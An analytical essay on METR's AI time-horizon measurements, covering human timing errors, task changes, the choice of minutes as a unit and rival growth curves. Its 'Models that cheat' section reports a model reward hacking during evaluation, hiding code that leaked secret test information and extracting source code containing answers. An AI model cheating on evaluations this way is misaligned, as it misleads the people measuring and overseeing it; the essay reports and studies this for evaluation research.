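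The mechanism is plausible, and METR's own comparison gives a rough idea of its possible size. If specialists were no faster on tasks lasting seconds but five times faster on 50-minute tasks, the ten doublings up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would become 7.7, and the doubling time would be about nine months. If they were 18 times faster on the 50-minute tasks, the doubling time would be a year. Growth would still be exponential in both cases if the specialists' advantage increased steadily with the logarithm of task length. These corrections are probably too large, because the 5-to-18-fold range describes people working on code they already maintained, not specialists in general.

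Some of Witkin's evidence points in the opposite direction. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Five minutes of overhead doubles the length of a five-minute task but barely changes an eight-hour one. Removing the overhead would shorten the short tasks proportionally more, which would lower the horizons of early models and make the growth since then look faster.

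METR's treatment of failed attempts may also hide some growth. A contractor who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that, but METR uses only the times of successful attempts. abstractapplic adds that contractors could drop tasks that were going badly and that METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, so the recorded times should be too low, especially for hard tasks. Kwa replies that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He accepts that the human times would increase under survival analysis, a statistical method that would count the six-hour failure as evidence of a longer task. Using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would also raise them by about 25%.

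### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler quantified several of these disputes in a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. METR's calculation treats the human completion time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead allowed for failed attempts, the small number of people timed on each task and tasks that nobody completed, then calculated how the extra uncertainty affects the horizons and the doubling time.

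Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is less than three weeks for a doubling time of seven months.

Witkin also points out, correctly, that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, which he expects to be enormous. Including it widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%, which partly answers his objection. The effect was limited because the small number of tasks had already made the intervals very wide.

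ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, either because it assigned them that way or because weaker people failed those tasks. The recorded times for hard tasks would then come from faster workers than the times for easy tasks. A typical professional would take longer on the hard tasks than METR recorded, so METR would be underestimating recent models' horizons and the rate of growth. Separating a person's speed from a task's difficulty requires knowing which attempts came from the same person. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

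In a reply to readers at Transformer, Witkin maintained that the chart should not change anyone's mind. He granted that it is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but thought it too noisy to show how fast. His doubt about the speed seems too strong for the long-run trend, because even an 18-fold error at the top would leave the horizon doubling about once a year. It is more reasonable for the acceleration in 2025, which depends on a few models and on tasks whose human completion times are mostly guesses.

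### Changing the tasks

The switch to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 by about a fifth, a bigger change than any ErnestScribbler found by varying the human times. METR notes that the new figure is inside the old confidence interval, but explains that this is weak reassurance because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept most of the old ones.

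The software that runs the models can also affect their measured horizons. When METR switched to new software but kept the original tasks, the horizon of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of mid-2024, fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 16 months later, rose from 122 minutes to 164. Opus 4.5's horizon fell slightly, so there is no clear pattern, but a change that METR considers minor can alter the ratio between two models' horizons by a factor of two.

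Kwa says METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. If the writers correctly predict what models will learn next, the next generation will do better on those tasks than on other work of the same length. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that some selection bias may remain.

### Models that cheat

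METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating, or reward hacking, than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

According to eWEEK (2026), a technology news site, the June 2026 model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, and the second number is far above that. Still, the scoring rule determines whether the model sits slightly below Opus 4.6, which is four months older, or far above every other model on the chart.

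The natural rule of counting every detected cheat as a failure can make the estimated horizon too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating that METR doesn't detect makes the estimate too high. If newer models cheat more often, or hide it better, both errors grow with release date, and nobody knows which is larger. METR also says that the prompts in its own scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

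### Models that have practised

Witkin also worries that models have already seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Of the 35 task families he could identify in METR's original set, 21 had public solutions or public task descriptions. Memorised answers would distort the trend if later models had seen more of them than earlier models had.

In Barry's comparison of public and private tasks, leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, and sometimes raised them, which is evidence against memorisation driving the trend. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these problems, on which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not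 trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks that Opus 4.6 is just good at optimisation problems, and that its result shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

However, Barry left out 34 of the 228 tasks, a much smaller share than Witkin flagged, so the private set probably still includes some tasks whose solutions are online.

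shash42's version of the worry doesn't require any leaked answers. METR has published a short description of every HCAST task, so a developer could write similar ones or buy them from a data vendor. Most of those between one and four hours involve cybersecurity or machine learning engineering, skills that AI companies want to improve anyway. shash42 does not accuse anyone of aiming at the chart. Ordinary commercial priorities would be enough to raise the scores, and they could raise scores on other coding benchmarks at the same time.

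Keeping the tasks secret doesn't protect against this, as Kwa acknowledges, because developers can turn almost anything a program can grade into a training exercise. To avoid overstating what models can do in real work, METR would have to write more realistic exercises than the companies do, which he calls hard. A model that has practised on similar problems can solve METR's tasks, so its horizon on them is correct, but it would be a mistake to expect the same growth on software work that its developer had no way to grade.

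## Checking whether the result depends on the unit

Even if METR had timed every task perfectly and no model had ever cheated, its chart would show exponential growth only in minutes of human time. Another measure based on the same models' test results could grow in a straight line or level off. Whether capability itself has grown exponentially therefore depends on whether minutes are the right unit for it.

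### Three growth curves from the same models

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, so replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500 loses nothing. An interval scale, the kind Lewis asks for, also gives the relative sizes of the gaps, but its zero can be arbitrary, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, and "doubled" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. Showing whether gains are getting larger requires at least an interval scale.

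The table shows four imaginary models.

| Model | Release | Tasks solved out of 100 | Time horizon | Professionals it outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 40 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| B | Month 7 | 50 | 30 minutes | 84% |
| C | Month 14 | 60 | 1 hour | 98% |
| D | Month 21 | 70 | 2 hours | 99.9% |

From each model to the next, the number of tasks solved rises by ten, the time horizon doubles, and the share of professionals outperformed rises by less and less. All three measures put the models in the same order. If we know only how the models rank in ability, progress could equally well be linear, exponential or slowing.

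METR's real data resemble the first two measures. Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed and found a roughly straight line up to 2024, then a steeper straight line. Each extra six percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. This is because METR's tasks range from about one second to about 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, so if they were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain about 6% of them.

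The choice between the two measures changes how a year of progress looks. By Lewis's figures, GPT-5 completed 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 75%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon.

### Lewis's argument about the axis

Lewis doubts that AI capability has a proper scale, because measuring it relies on two links. The first connects a test score to the skill being tested, and the second connects that skill to whatever people mean by capability. These links can be loose and still support a ranking. Someone who gets six answers out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four. But it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better, because the size of a difference in scores reflects the size of a difference in capability only if both links are nearly exact.

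He applies this check to each of the usual measures. Chess ratings do well because they convert into odds of winning, which can double. But the best chess programs never lose to people, which makes their odds of winning infinite, and few would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess. The spacing between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from the assumptions of the statistical model that combines its benchmarks.

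Time horizons have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so Lewis disputes whether capability is proportional to them. If it were, the rise from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible, although he notes that when horizons are measured at an 80% success rate, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

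Any quantity that doubles quickly has this property. When the number of components on a chip doubles, the new chip gains as many components as the old one had in total, which is no reason to doubt the count. Lewis's example is therefore compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, but it shows that most people's sense of how much better a model has become isn't proportional to its horizon. That is a problem for anyone who treats a doubled horizon as doubled capability.

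### What human time adds

The main reply to Lewis is that minutes have a meaning outside the test. A benchmark designer can make scores rise faster or slower by adding easy or hard questions, but a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task whatever other tasks are in the set. Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, also distrusts the shapes of benchmark curves, but counts METR's time horizon among the "natural" metrics because it estimates a real-world quantity. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so the unit has some economic meaning.

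This reply is enough for the measurement claim. Anyone who says that the time horizon doubled has named the unit, and converting it to another scale would produce a different claim. The general claim is harder to defend in this way, because the fact that time has a true zero doesn't mean that ability has one. Scholl, in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, gives the example of Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. It makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard as Shannon's.

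In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) put a similar problem to Rein, who co-wrote METR's paper. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand may take a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how. The two tasks are therefore close together when measured by human time, which may understate real differences in difficulty.

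Rein replied that METR wanted to factor out expertise because other benchmarks already measure it. Models could solve olympiad mathematics problems while still failing at errands, and he hoped that time would capture something closer to agency, the ability to finish a long piece of work. He added that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa. In the 1940s, someone judging by the cost of paying people to multiply ten-digit numbers would have thought machines were a long way from doing it.

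That is a good reason to measure time, but it also limits what the chart can show. Rein was describing one dimension of ability, and we can infer little from exponential growth in that dimension about the expertise METR deliberately left out.

Still, capability can grow exponentially without being proportional to the horizon. If it is proportional to the square root of the horizon, it doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Any fixed positive power of the horizon also grows exponentially. But if capability grows with the logarithm of the horizon, it gains the same amount every seven months, so its growth is linear.

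Thomas Kwa has guessed that doubling the horizon might make work on tasks much longer than the horizon only about 1.2 times faster. A person would need to step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer because they would have more unfamiliar code to understand. If every doubling brought the same 1.2-fold gain, the speed of that work would also grow exponentially, doubling about every 27 months. But the gain may not stay constant, and if it shrinks, usefulness could grow much closer to linearly.

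### Complexity and time

Kwa made that guess in an exchange with Lewis under shash42's post *How to game the METR plot*, where he also suggested that the time people need for a task rises roughly exponentially with how complex it seems. People naturally think of a complex task as several simpler ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the store, shopping and driving back.

Suppose a task at the lowest level of complexity takes one minute, and each task at a higher level combines three tasks from the level below. Tasks at the next four levels take three, nine, 27 and 81 minutes. If models advance one level every 11 months, their time horizon doubles about every seven months. The same progress is therefore linear when measured in levels and exponential when measured in minutes.

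Lewis proposes nearly the same relation, in which the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. He cites research on human testing, where completion times tend to be lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and differences in ability multiply the time taken.

Kwa and Lewis therefore largely agree about the mathematics but draw different conclusions from it. Kwa uses it to explain why an exponential in time is a natural result. Lewis takes it to mean that the exponential may describe how people complete tasks, while AI ability has improved steadily. Time horizons can't be used to tell which reading is right, because both predict the same horizons.

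Some evidence supports the relation itself. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together from successes and failures. The test-takers were AI models, and the items included METR's original 170 tasks. The difficulty estimates did not use the times humans took on the tasks, yet they were roughly linear in the logarithm of those times. Each extra unit of difficulty went with a 2.26-fold increase in human time, and the straight line accounted for 81% of the variation.

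Liu and colleagues then used that line to predict human times for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges. They left out challenges that no model had solved. For 92.3% of the rest, the prediction was between half and twice the time of the first human solution. That suggests the relation holds for at least some tasks METR did not choose, but the predictions correlated only modestly with the recorded times (R² = 0.45).

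The match supports Kwa's suggestion less than it first appears to, because a task can be difficult for a model without seeming complex to a person. The method's logistic curve also determines the spacing of the difficulty scale. Liu and colleagues accept that the scale has no meaning until it is anchored to something outside it, in this case human time. They also report that horizons double about every six months, but they used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes, so their result is not an independent check on the unit.

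A more direct test would compare human times with a separate measure of complexity. Rein told Filan that METR had tried counting the actions a task requires but found it hard to learn much from the results. Messiness ratings are subjective. One of Rein's colleagues would call none of METR's tasks messy, since they are all scored automatically.

Kwa's idea also fits some long tasks better than others. One of METR's hard tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old method of computing digital fingerprints. Rein said this task is hard more because it requires expertise than because it takes many actions. Scholl's example of information theory is more extreme, because nobody could have listed the simpler tasks in advance.

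### Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible function of it:

*p*(*t*) = σ(α − β*f*(log₂ *t*))

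As before, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success and σ is the logistic function. Each AI has its own ability α, but all share the slope β and the function *f*, which converts human time into difficulty. *f* can be curved but never decreases, so longer tasks cannot become easier on average. If *f* is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's method with a shared slope.

They also fitted a fuller version based on item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what its human time predicts, and allows tasks in the same family to be unusually hard or easy together. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to have the same outcome. When METR ran an AI several times on one task, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the simpler fit predicts about 60% for independent runs. Six runs on one task therefore give much less evidence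 than single runs on six different tasks.

A flexible curve nearly always matches the data it was fitted to more closely than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian judged it by its predictions on other data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. Keeping each family in one group prevented a curve from scoring well by predicting near-copies of tasks it had been fitted to.

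The comparison used four scoring rules and three ways of weighting tasks, for 12 measures in all. One rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the AI succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. On average, both flexible versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the difference was inconclusive.

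The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Between those points, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

The choice of unit can have a large effect on a trend. As an invented example, suppose that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes one unit of ability, raising it from 30 to 300 minutes takes three, and AIs gain one unit every six months. The horizon then doubles about every 1.8 months until it reaches 30 minutes and every 5.4 months after that. Someone looking only at the horizon would see fast progress followed by a slowdown, even though ability had improved steadily.

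### Ability scores without minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores α without converting them into minutes. The scores have an arbitrary zero and unit, so Nguyen and Fithian chose the zero and unit that brought them closest to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two series then almost coincided, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons were closer to these ability scores than to the horizons from the flexible curve, which differed from METR's mainly in the two-to-30-minute band.

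The straight-line method uses an AI's results on every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has only a limited effect on the estimate. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of general success on its tasks, labeled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think such a measure is still valuable, but say METR's estimates should not be called time horizons if the true curve bends.

This supports part of Lewis's argument, since ability on this scale has grown roughly linearly where METR's chart shows an exponential. But the same scores can also show exponential growth without using human time, because adding a fixed amount to an AI's ability multiplies its odds of success on every task by the same factor. With a slope of 0.6, like the one used earlier for GPT-5, each doubling of the horizon multiplies those odds by about 1.8. If horizons double every seven months, the odds of completing any task double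 about every eight months.

Odds have a true zero, so this is a proper exponential, though only over the range where the logistic curve holds. Odds, like minutes, measure something definite, but that doesn't establish that either is proportional to capability.

The bend also matters less for the long-run trend than for shorter ones. A rise from seconds to hours passes through the whole flat band, and the two sets of horizons agree much better on either side of it. A trend that begins with GPT-4, at about four minutes, starts inside the band, so its slope depends more on the choice of curve. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth that METR observed.

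### What would make the unit valid

Nguyen and Fithian treat the choice of unit as a matter of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what people want it to measure. Of the conditions for validity, they assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single ability score and a single difficulty score describe the results well, and that human time is accurate and has a consistent meaning. They test two others, predictiveness (whether human time predicts which tasks AIs can do) and comparability (whether equal increases in the horizon mean the same thing everywhere).

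METR's tasks do well on predictiveness overall but badly between two and 30 minutes. An AI with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success on tasks of every length, so nearly two doublings on the chart correspond to little practical difference on METR's tasks. Comparability fails because doublings correspond to larger differences when tasks are longer.

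A unit that fails in places can sometimes be replaced. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by which ones scratch which others, but later tests made it possible to measure hardness on ratio scales, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explains. AI research does not yet have such a scale for capability in general, though the flexible curve shows where equal multiples of human time stop being comparable.

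The curve covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become flat or unusually steep beyond that. Until someone fits the curve to results from METR's newest and longest tasks, there is no good reason to assume that going from 20 hours to 200 is as large an advance as going from two hours to 20.

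## Comparing the exponential with rival curves

Accepting human time as the unit still leaves open which curve to draw through METR's points. Several curves fit those points closely but then diverge, sometimes within months. The measurement claim holds only if the exponential fits clearly better than its rivals, and any forecast depends even more on which curve is right.

### Five candidates

In these formulas *H* is the time horizon, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data.

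| Curve | Formula | On a logarithmic chart | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *H* = *a* + *bt* | Rises ever more slowly | The same number of extra minutes every month |
| Exponential | *H* = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*) | A straight line | The same doubling time throughout |
| S-shaped (sigmoid or logistic) | *H* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *τ*))) | Straight at first, then flat | The horizon levels off at the ceiling *K* |
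| Two exponentials with a break | Doubling time *d*₁ before a certain date, *d*₂ after it | Two straight lines | The recent doubling time continues |
| Faster than exponential (here a hyperbola) | *H* = *A*/(*T* − *t*)^*q* | Bends upwards | Ever shorter doublings, with the horizon growing past any limit by date *T* |

A linear curve fits poorly. A straight line from almost nothing in early 2019 to 50 minutes in February 2025 would put the time horizon at 34 minutes in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, but METR originally estimated GPT-4's horizon at about five minutes. In its March 2025 paper, METR also compared the exponential with a hyperbola, and it reports that the exponential fitted much better than either the line or the hyperbola. But that comparison stops at March 2025, before most of the recent fast growth.

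### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Write *E* for the value that a pure exponential would have on a given date. The logistic formula then becomes

*H* = *E*/(1 + *E*/*K*)

While the exponential's value *E* is a small fraction of the S-curve's ceiling *K*, the two curves almost coincide. When the exponential gives 50 minutes, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) gives 47.6 minutes, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 minutes (a working month) gives 49.8. Telling those two ceilings apart would require measuring the time horizon to within about 4%, but METR's usual error is a factor of two.

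The S-curve falls to half the exponential only when *E* equals *K*. This is also its turning point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the month before. With errors of this size, a ceiling is therefore hard to detect until growth is close to the turning point, although data from many models makes this slightly easier.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve: a ceiling can't be detected until growth is near the turning point, and METR has seen no slowdown. But if the first reason is right, the lack of a slowdown so far is little evidence against a ceiling at, say, ten times the current horizon.

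### Minutes or logarithms

The usual way to fit a curve is to adjust its constants to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. METR measures those gaps in logarithms. If a curve gives twice the measured horizon for both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes), each error is one doubling in logarithms, so the two count equally. In minutes, the errors are 5.4 and 137, their squares are about 29 and 18,800, and GPT-5 counts for roughly 640 times as much as GPT-4.

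A curve fitted to horizons in minutes or hours depends almost entirely on the last few models, and it can miss the early ones by large factors while adding almost nothing to the total error. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits this data better because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. An uncertainty of a factor of two means a couple of minutes for an early model and several hours for a recent one.

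Mixing the two methods is worse than using either alone. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a LessWrong post written after the release of GPT-5, reported that a hyperbola fit better than an exponential. Its author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in ordinary units, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. Another user, gjm, noticed this and found that the exponential did better when both curves were treated the same way. The author added a correction saying there was "so far no experimental confirmation" of the hyperbola.

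### A sigmoid that turns in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the best-known argument for an S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves. Their fit puts the inflection point in the past, at 6 June 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit puts it far in the future.

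Ge and colleagues' sigmoid matches the data closely. It typically misses by about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340). But METR did not fit its exponential to minimise errors in minutes, and the exponential has two constants while the sigmoid has three. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that curves fitted in such different ways are not directly comparable.

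They don't state a ceiling, but their formula implies one. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which here is 6 June 2025, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. METR put OpenAI's o3, released that April, at 1 hour 32 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo. A straight line between them gives a horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, which makes the ceiling about 3.4 hours.

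| Model | Measured horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (interval 1.8 to 20.4) | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | More than 16 hours | More than 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | About 12 |

METR published the first of these figures, for Opus 4.5, in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. That result alone could not refute the sigmoid, because its interval extends well below the curve's 3.4-hour ceiling. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint's date, and the whole interval for that model is above the ceiling.

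The change of task set complicates this comparison slightly. GPT-5's horizon is 1.55 times as long on TH1.1 as on the original tasks. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same factor gives 5.3 hours, which is at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. The exact value of METR's measurement for Mythos Preview is unreliable, and GPT-6 Astra's measurement comes from another task set, but no plausible adjustment would reduce a working week to five hours, so the simple sigmoid was wrong.

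The logistic curve's shape was already a poor match for METR's revised data, TH1.1. The doubling time on a logistic curve can only get longer, but in TH1.1 it got shorter for recent models.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, lists the paper as its first example of people announcing an S-curve too early. The next two are energy forecasters' repeated predictions that solar installations would level off and the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates were about to flatten. According to the essay, every exponential ends, but forecasters keep placing the end at the time they make the forecast.

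Ge and colleagues were more careful in the body of the paper than in its headline claims. They called continued exponential improvement plausible and wrote that data alone could not rule out either alternative. The version for the ICML machine learning conference is nevertheless titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In it, they also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts, and what happened to the June 2025 turning point is a good argument for that.

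### Two S-curves multiplied together

The paper's second model deserves a separate judgment, because it makes a different prediction and has a mechanism behind it. Ge and colleagues propose that the base model and its reasoning ability are two technologies whose contributions multiply:

*H* = *γ*₁ · *B*(*t*) · (1 + *γ*₂ · *R*(*t*))

*B* is base capability, which comes from model size, the amount of training data and ordinary fine-tuning. *R* is reasoning capability and counts only for reasoning models. *B* and *R* each follow their own logistic curve from 0 to 1, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes. On this account, base capability grew exponentially until more scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total growing.

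Ge and colleagues fitted this model to the successes and failures on individual tasks, so the objection to fitting in minutes doesn't apply. The base capability curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

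They also prove a theorem about a simplified case, the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the components' growth rates add. Each component contributes its full rate until it approaches its turning point, and its contribution then falls to almost nothing. Total growth is exponential until the first turning point, slows as each component turns, and stops after the last.

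In that simplified case, the growth rate can only fall. In METR's data it rose after 2024, so the theorem doesn't describe what happened. The fitted model allows growth to speed up because it adds a factor for reasoning, starting with the first reasoning models.

Ge and colleagues argue for S-curves over exponentials by comparing two versions of this model. The mean squared error is 204 with logistic components and 2,875 with exponential components. But METR's simple exponential, a special case of the two-part exponential with the reasoning contribution at zero, had an error of 340. A two-part exponential chosen to minimise this error could not have done worse than 340. The comparison therefore reflects the fitting method as well as the shape of the curves, so it is weak evidence about which shape is right.

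The model's forecast can be checked in the same way as the simple sigmoid's. *R* is one half at its turning point and *B* has already passed its own, so each can at most double from there. The final ceiling must therefore be less than four times the June 2026 horizon. According to the paper, the model was still close to METR's line at that date, and a seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes puts the line at four to five hours. The ceiling is therefore less than 20 hours, or less than ten if base capability had nearly stopped growing.

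A 40-hour horizon in November is at least twice what the fitted model allows. But METR's seven-month exponential was also far too low, so the model's error doesn't favour that exponential over the two-part model. Ge and colleagues estimated the wrong dates and sizes, but their broader idea, that reasoning is a wave of progress that will eventually run out, could still hold with a later turning point. In late November, Faisal reported no break in METR's trend, but that was less than six months after the supposed turning point.

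Anyone who forecasts with this idea has to say when the wave will end and why. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who predicts a plateau must do the same. For people who have no model of the causes, it suggests using Lindy's law, under which the median estimate of how much longer a trend will last is the time it has already lasted. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the law gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of less than two.

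That calculation depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have begun. If the rate changed in late 2024, the faster trend is only about two years old. Under the same rule, its median remaining duration is then about two years, and it has a one-in-three chance of ending within one year.

### Equal fits and different futures

A reanalysis posted in 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows that in-sample fit does little to settle which curve is right. It uses item response theory and lets ability follow one of four curves over time. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve has a ceiling.

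All four fit the TH1.1 results about equally well. The forecasts differ enormously:

| Growth of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages, and the 95% intervals overlap. The author also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. Adding METR's older models introduced a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

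### Epoch AI's test on later data

A tougher test is to fit each curve to the data available at some past date and see how well it predicts what came next. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from April, did this with four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1
- a mathematics index, built from competition problems and from FrontierMath, a set of much harder ones
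- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code

Epoch AI also used item response theory for the two indices it built, so a straight line on them means exponential growth in the odds of success. The report rescaled the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This makes its scores look like those of the Epoch Capabilities Index but doesn't affect the shape of the trend.

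Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, with *y* as the score and *t* as the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | One exponential |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two exponentials, with a possible jump |
| Line with at most one break | One line, or two that meet | One exponential, or two that meet |
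| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slightly faster than exponential |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steadily shrinking doubling time |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite at date *t*₀ |

The test starts with a short stretch of data, ending in January 2024 for METR's horizons and between June 2024 and January 2025 for the others. Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to that stretch, measured each one's errors on the later points, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

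Epoch AI checked whether its results depended on the choice of data. It selected models in several ways, for instance by using only those that set a record, or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In one version, it filled in daily values between releases so that a month with many releases wouldn't look like faster progress. It also removed single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether another curve would then do better. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

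On three of the four metrics, progress had sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall for those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. For the time horizon, that would mean a doubling time a third to a half as long.

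Several of the faster-than-exponential curves also predicted well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. A break and a smooth acceleration are hard to tell apart with so few years of data. METR had similarly noticed in January that the long-run trend became slightly less linear after the switch to TH1.1.

Part of the speed-up in METR's series could come from the flat band that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, much of which frontier models crossed in 2024. But the horizon kept doubling about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, when it was well above the band. The band also can't explain a speed-up in mathematics, which Epoch AI measured without using human times.

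WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single line predicted it best and there was no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also warns that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a real break.

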